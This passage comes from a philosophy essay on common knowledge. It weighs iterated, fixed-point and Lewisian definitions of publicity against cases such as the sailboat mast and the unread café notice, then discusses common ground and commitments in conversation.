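Several philosophers have proposed returning to Lewis's account. *What Is Common Knowledge?* (2011) argues in its abstract that the usual infinite definition is incompatible with Lewis's purpose. Paternotte, in *Realistic common knowledge*, adds that even careful readers of Lewis make his account too demanding. They treat a reason to believe as something like a proof, which only a perfect reasoner could follow through every order. But Lewis explicitly allowed inductive reasons. Paternotte instead treats a reason to believe as a good reason of this ordinary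 kind and represents it by a degree of belief.

In the simplest version of this idea, someone has reason to believe whatever she considers at least 90% likely. Her confidence doesn't shrink at each order, as 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 and so on, because every order comes from the same basis. Let A again be the state of affairs in which Hugo has promised Clare that he will return. Suppose that whenever either of them is 90% sure of A, they are also 90% sure that he will return and 90% sure that both are 90% sure of A. If Clare is 90% sure of A, she is then 90% sure that Hugo is too. Whenever he is, he is also 90% sure that he will return, so she is at least 90% sure that he is 90% sure of returning. The same argument gives at least 90% at every later order.

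This allows publicity among people who can't be certain of anything about one another, as Paternotte intends, but it helps less with the sailboat case. Suppose that the contestants start with no opinion about the mast's height, that they are as likely to overestimate it as to underestimate it, and that their errors are about the same size at every height. When the mast looks taller than 100 cm to Roman, he considers it more than 50% likely that it is, and more than 50% likely that it looks that way to Columba. The same holds for her. They therefore have common 1/2-belief that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

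If all this is common certainty, any higher threshold fails because Lederman's probabilistic chain applies. Each order in the chain requires the mast to look slightly taller than the previous order did.

A threshold of 1/2 is more than enough to explain why the contestants press their buttons. The penalty is only a tenth of the prize, so pressing is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is greater than 1/11. But someone who thinks a claim is barely more likely than not hardly has good reason to believe it. The probabilistic version of Lewis is therefore a better explanation of the contestants' behavior than of why the height of the mast is public. Bozdag and Roy reach a different verdict on the same case because their model does not treat reasons as high probabilities.

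### Are Lewis's conditions too weak?

The café customers have excellent reason to believe that the café takes only cash, but both take out their cards. If publicity is supposed to explain what people do, a definition that counts the notice as public seems too weak. The natural fix is to require that everyone has taken in the basis, so that the notice isn't public while nobody has read it.

People may also fail to draw conclusions from a basis they have taken in. Lewis has a good reply, which Bart Geurts's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) calls one of the least appreciated features of Lewis's theory. People have reasons for belief at every order, but they form beliefs only for the first few orders, as far as their mental resources allow. The reasons explain which beliefs people can properly form about one another, and the beliefs explain what they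 do. On this view, a public fact is one that people can rely on together, even if they haven't yet done so.

The shared-standards premise raises the worry that Lewis has assumed the publicity he set out to explain. He can avoid this if each person takes others to reason as she does. How much similarity each must assume depends on the case. If a tree falls in front of two strangers who share no language, each needs only to suppose that the other has ordinary eyes and ears. With a red pennant over a clubhouse, they must also share a code. This seems about right, since the falling tree is public between almost any two people who see it together, while the pennant's meaning is public only among people who know the code.

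A third complaint is that almost anything could count as a "state of affairs", so artificial ones might make too much public. Bozdag and Roy take it for granted that the arrangement of the stage is a basis. Suppose that Clare and Hugo are talking, and each has privately read that the bridge is closed. The state of affairs in which they are talking *and* the bridge is closed can't serve as a basis for common knowledge of the closure, because it fails Lewis's second condition. Clare has no reason to believe that Hugo knows about the bridge, so this combined state doesn't indicate to her that he has reason to believe that it holds.

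If p is already public, then the state of affairs in which p is public may well meet all three conditions, artificial as it is. Accepting it as a basis makes no new facts public, but it doesn't explain why p is public. We can therefore require a description of the basis that doesn't mention publicity. Even Lewis's own example needs care, because Schiffer and others have analysed telling somebody something in terms of common knowledge. If they are right, "Hugo told Clare" already contains what we want to explain. We can instead say that Hugo, standing a metre from Clare in a quiet room and facing her, said the words "I'll come back tomorrow". This description doesn't mention publicity, and it meets the three conditions equally well.

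### The cases compared

The table applies the three definitions to the cases from earlier sections. The first two definitions are stated in terms of knowledge. The "Lewis" column uses Lewis's original conditions with the shared-standards premise, and doesn't require that everyone has taken in the basis.

| Case | Does it seem public? | Iterated | Fixed point | Lewis | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
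| Announcement about Maine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If small differences in hearing break the series, the iterated and fixed-point verdicts change to no. |
| Layered whispers | No | No | No | No | Someone who thinks that four levels are enough would call the later whispers public. |
| Infinitely many messages to each student | Unclear | Yes | Depends | Depends | The fixed point, and a Lewisian basis made of proofs, require students who can treat all the messages as one piece of evidence. |
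| Taps that never stop: Bob's number isn't 0 | Probably | Yes | No | Depends | There is a basis if inductive reasons count, but not if reasons must be proofs. |
| Sailboat: the mast is taller than 100 cm | Yes | No | No | Depends | Lewis's conditions may fail if Roman has reason to believe only that the mast looks *roughly* the same to Columba. |
| Wrong platform number | Disputed | No | No | Yes | If we replace knowledge with belief, the iterated and fixed-point verdicts can change to yes. |
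| Unread café notice | No | No | No | Depends | The verdict is yes only if people can have reason to believe what they haven't noticed. |

The cases give little reason to prefer the fixed-point definition to the iterated one. The two disagree only where infinitely many pieces of evidence arrive separately. If it seems out in the open between Ann and Bob that his number isn't 0, the case of the endless taps even favours the iterated definition. The better argument for the fixed-point definition is the general one that when information is public, the fact that it is public should be public too.

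The sailboat and the wrong platform number distinguish Lewis's definition from the others more clearly. If the platform number is public, a definition that requires knowledge is wrong, and if the height of the mast is public, replacing knowledge with belief doesn't help, at least if Lederman's arguments succeed. Lewis's definition can count both as public, and it also gets the café right once it requires that people have taken in the basis. With that requirement, it seems to fit the cases best, although its advantage on the sailboat depends on a view of reasons that nobody has fully worked out yet.

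### Common ground in conversation

The choice of definition matters in the study of language. Speakers rely on information they presume they share, which philosophers and linguists call the *common ground*. Stalnaker (2002) traces the term to lectures by Paul Grice. If Betty emails Fred and Barney separately that she will be in town tomorrow, both men know it. If she sends them a joint email, her visit also becomes common ground between them, and either can say "Shall we invite her to dinner?" without explaining why she could come.

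In Stalnaker's early and simplest model, the common ground is a set of possible worlds, and an assertion removes the worlds in which it is false. Geurts objects that the same set could equally well represent information that two people merely happen to share. We have to add an account of publicity to distinguish common ground from such information.

Iterated *knowledge* is a poor account of common ground, because two people can have it as common ground that Napoleon was Greek, and nobody can know something false. Iterated belief can be false, but Geurts doubts that people have the infinitely many beliefs it requires. Schiffer compared the higher levels to an Oxford don's knowledge that his grandmother never married Mussolini. Geurts replies that the don would agree to this at once if asked, whereas nobody would readily claim to have knowledge at the 76th level. Lederman notes that linguists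 have offered few arguments that conversation needs every level, and that something weaker might explain the same facts about language.

Lewis's reasons avoid both problems, but people also accept things that they have no reason to believe. Two historians may agree to suppose, for the sake of argument, that Napoleon won at Waterloo. His victory is then part of their common ground, although both have excellent reason to believe that he lost. Stalnaker therefore defines common ground by *acceptance*, which means treating something as true for the purposes of the conversation. A follower of Lewis can accommodate this by saying that the historians' acceptance of the victory is public, with their agreement as the basis, even though the victory itself is not.

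The opposite case is harder. A driver stopped for speeding tells the police officer that he is in a hurry and asks whether they can settle the matter right now. Both believe that he is offering a bribe, and both may realise that the other believes it. His remark, made face to face, could easily be a Lewisian basis for common knowledge of the offer. Yet he hasn't put the offer on the record, and he can still deny having made it.

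Geurts explains cases like this with *commitments*, which are relations between people. If Fred tells Barney that he saw a squirrel on the roof, Fred makes a commitment to Barney that what he said is true. Barney may doubt Fred's eyesight and decline to share the commitment, but he can still accept that Fred has it. Geurts proposes that one person has a commitment to another only if the other accepts it in this sense. Together with the principle that people are committed to having the commitments they have, this produces commitments of every order, much as a basis produces reasons. The driver has made his offer obvious without committing himself to it, so it isn't common ground in Geurts's sense.

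This seems to be a real distinction that none of the three definitions captures. They could still be right about publicity, because the bribe may well be out in the open between the driver and the officer. The driver has avoided making an explicit offer that the officer could hold him to.
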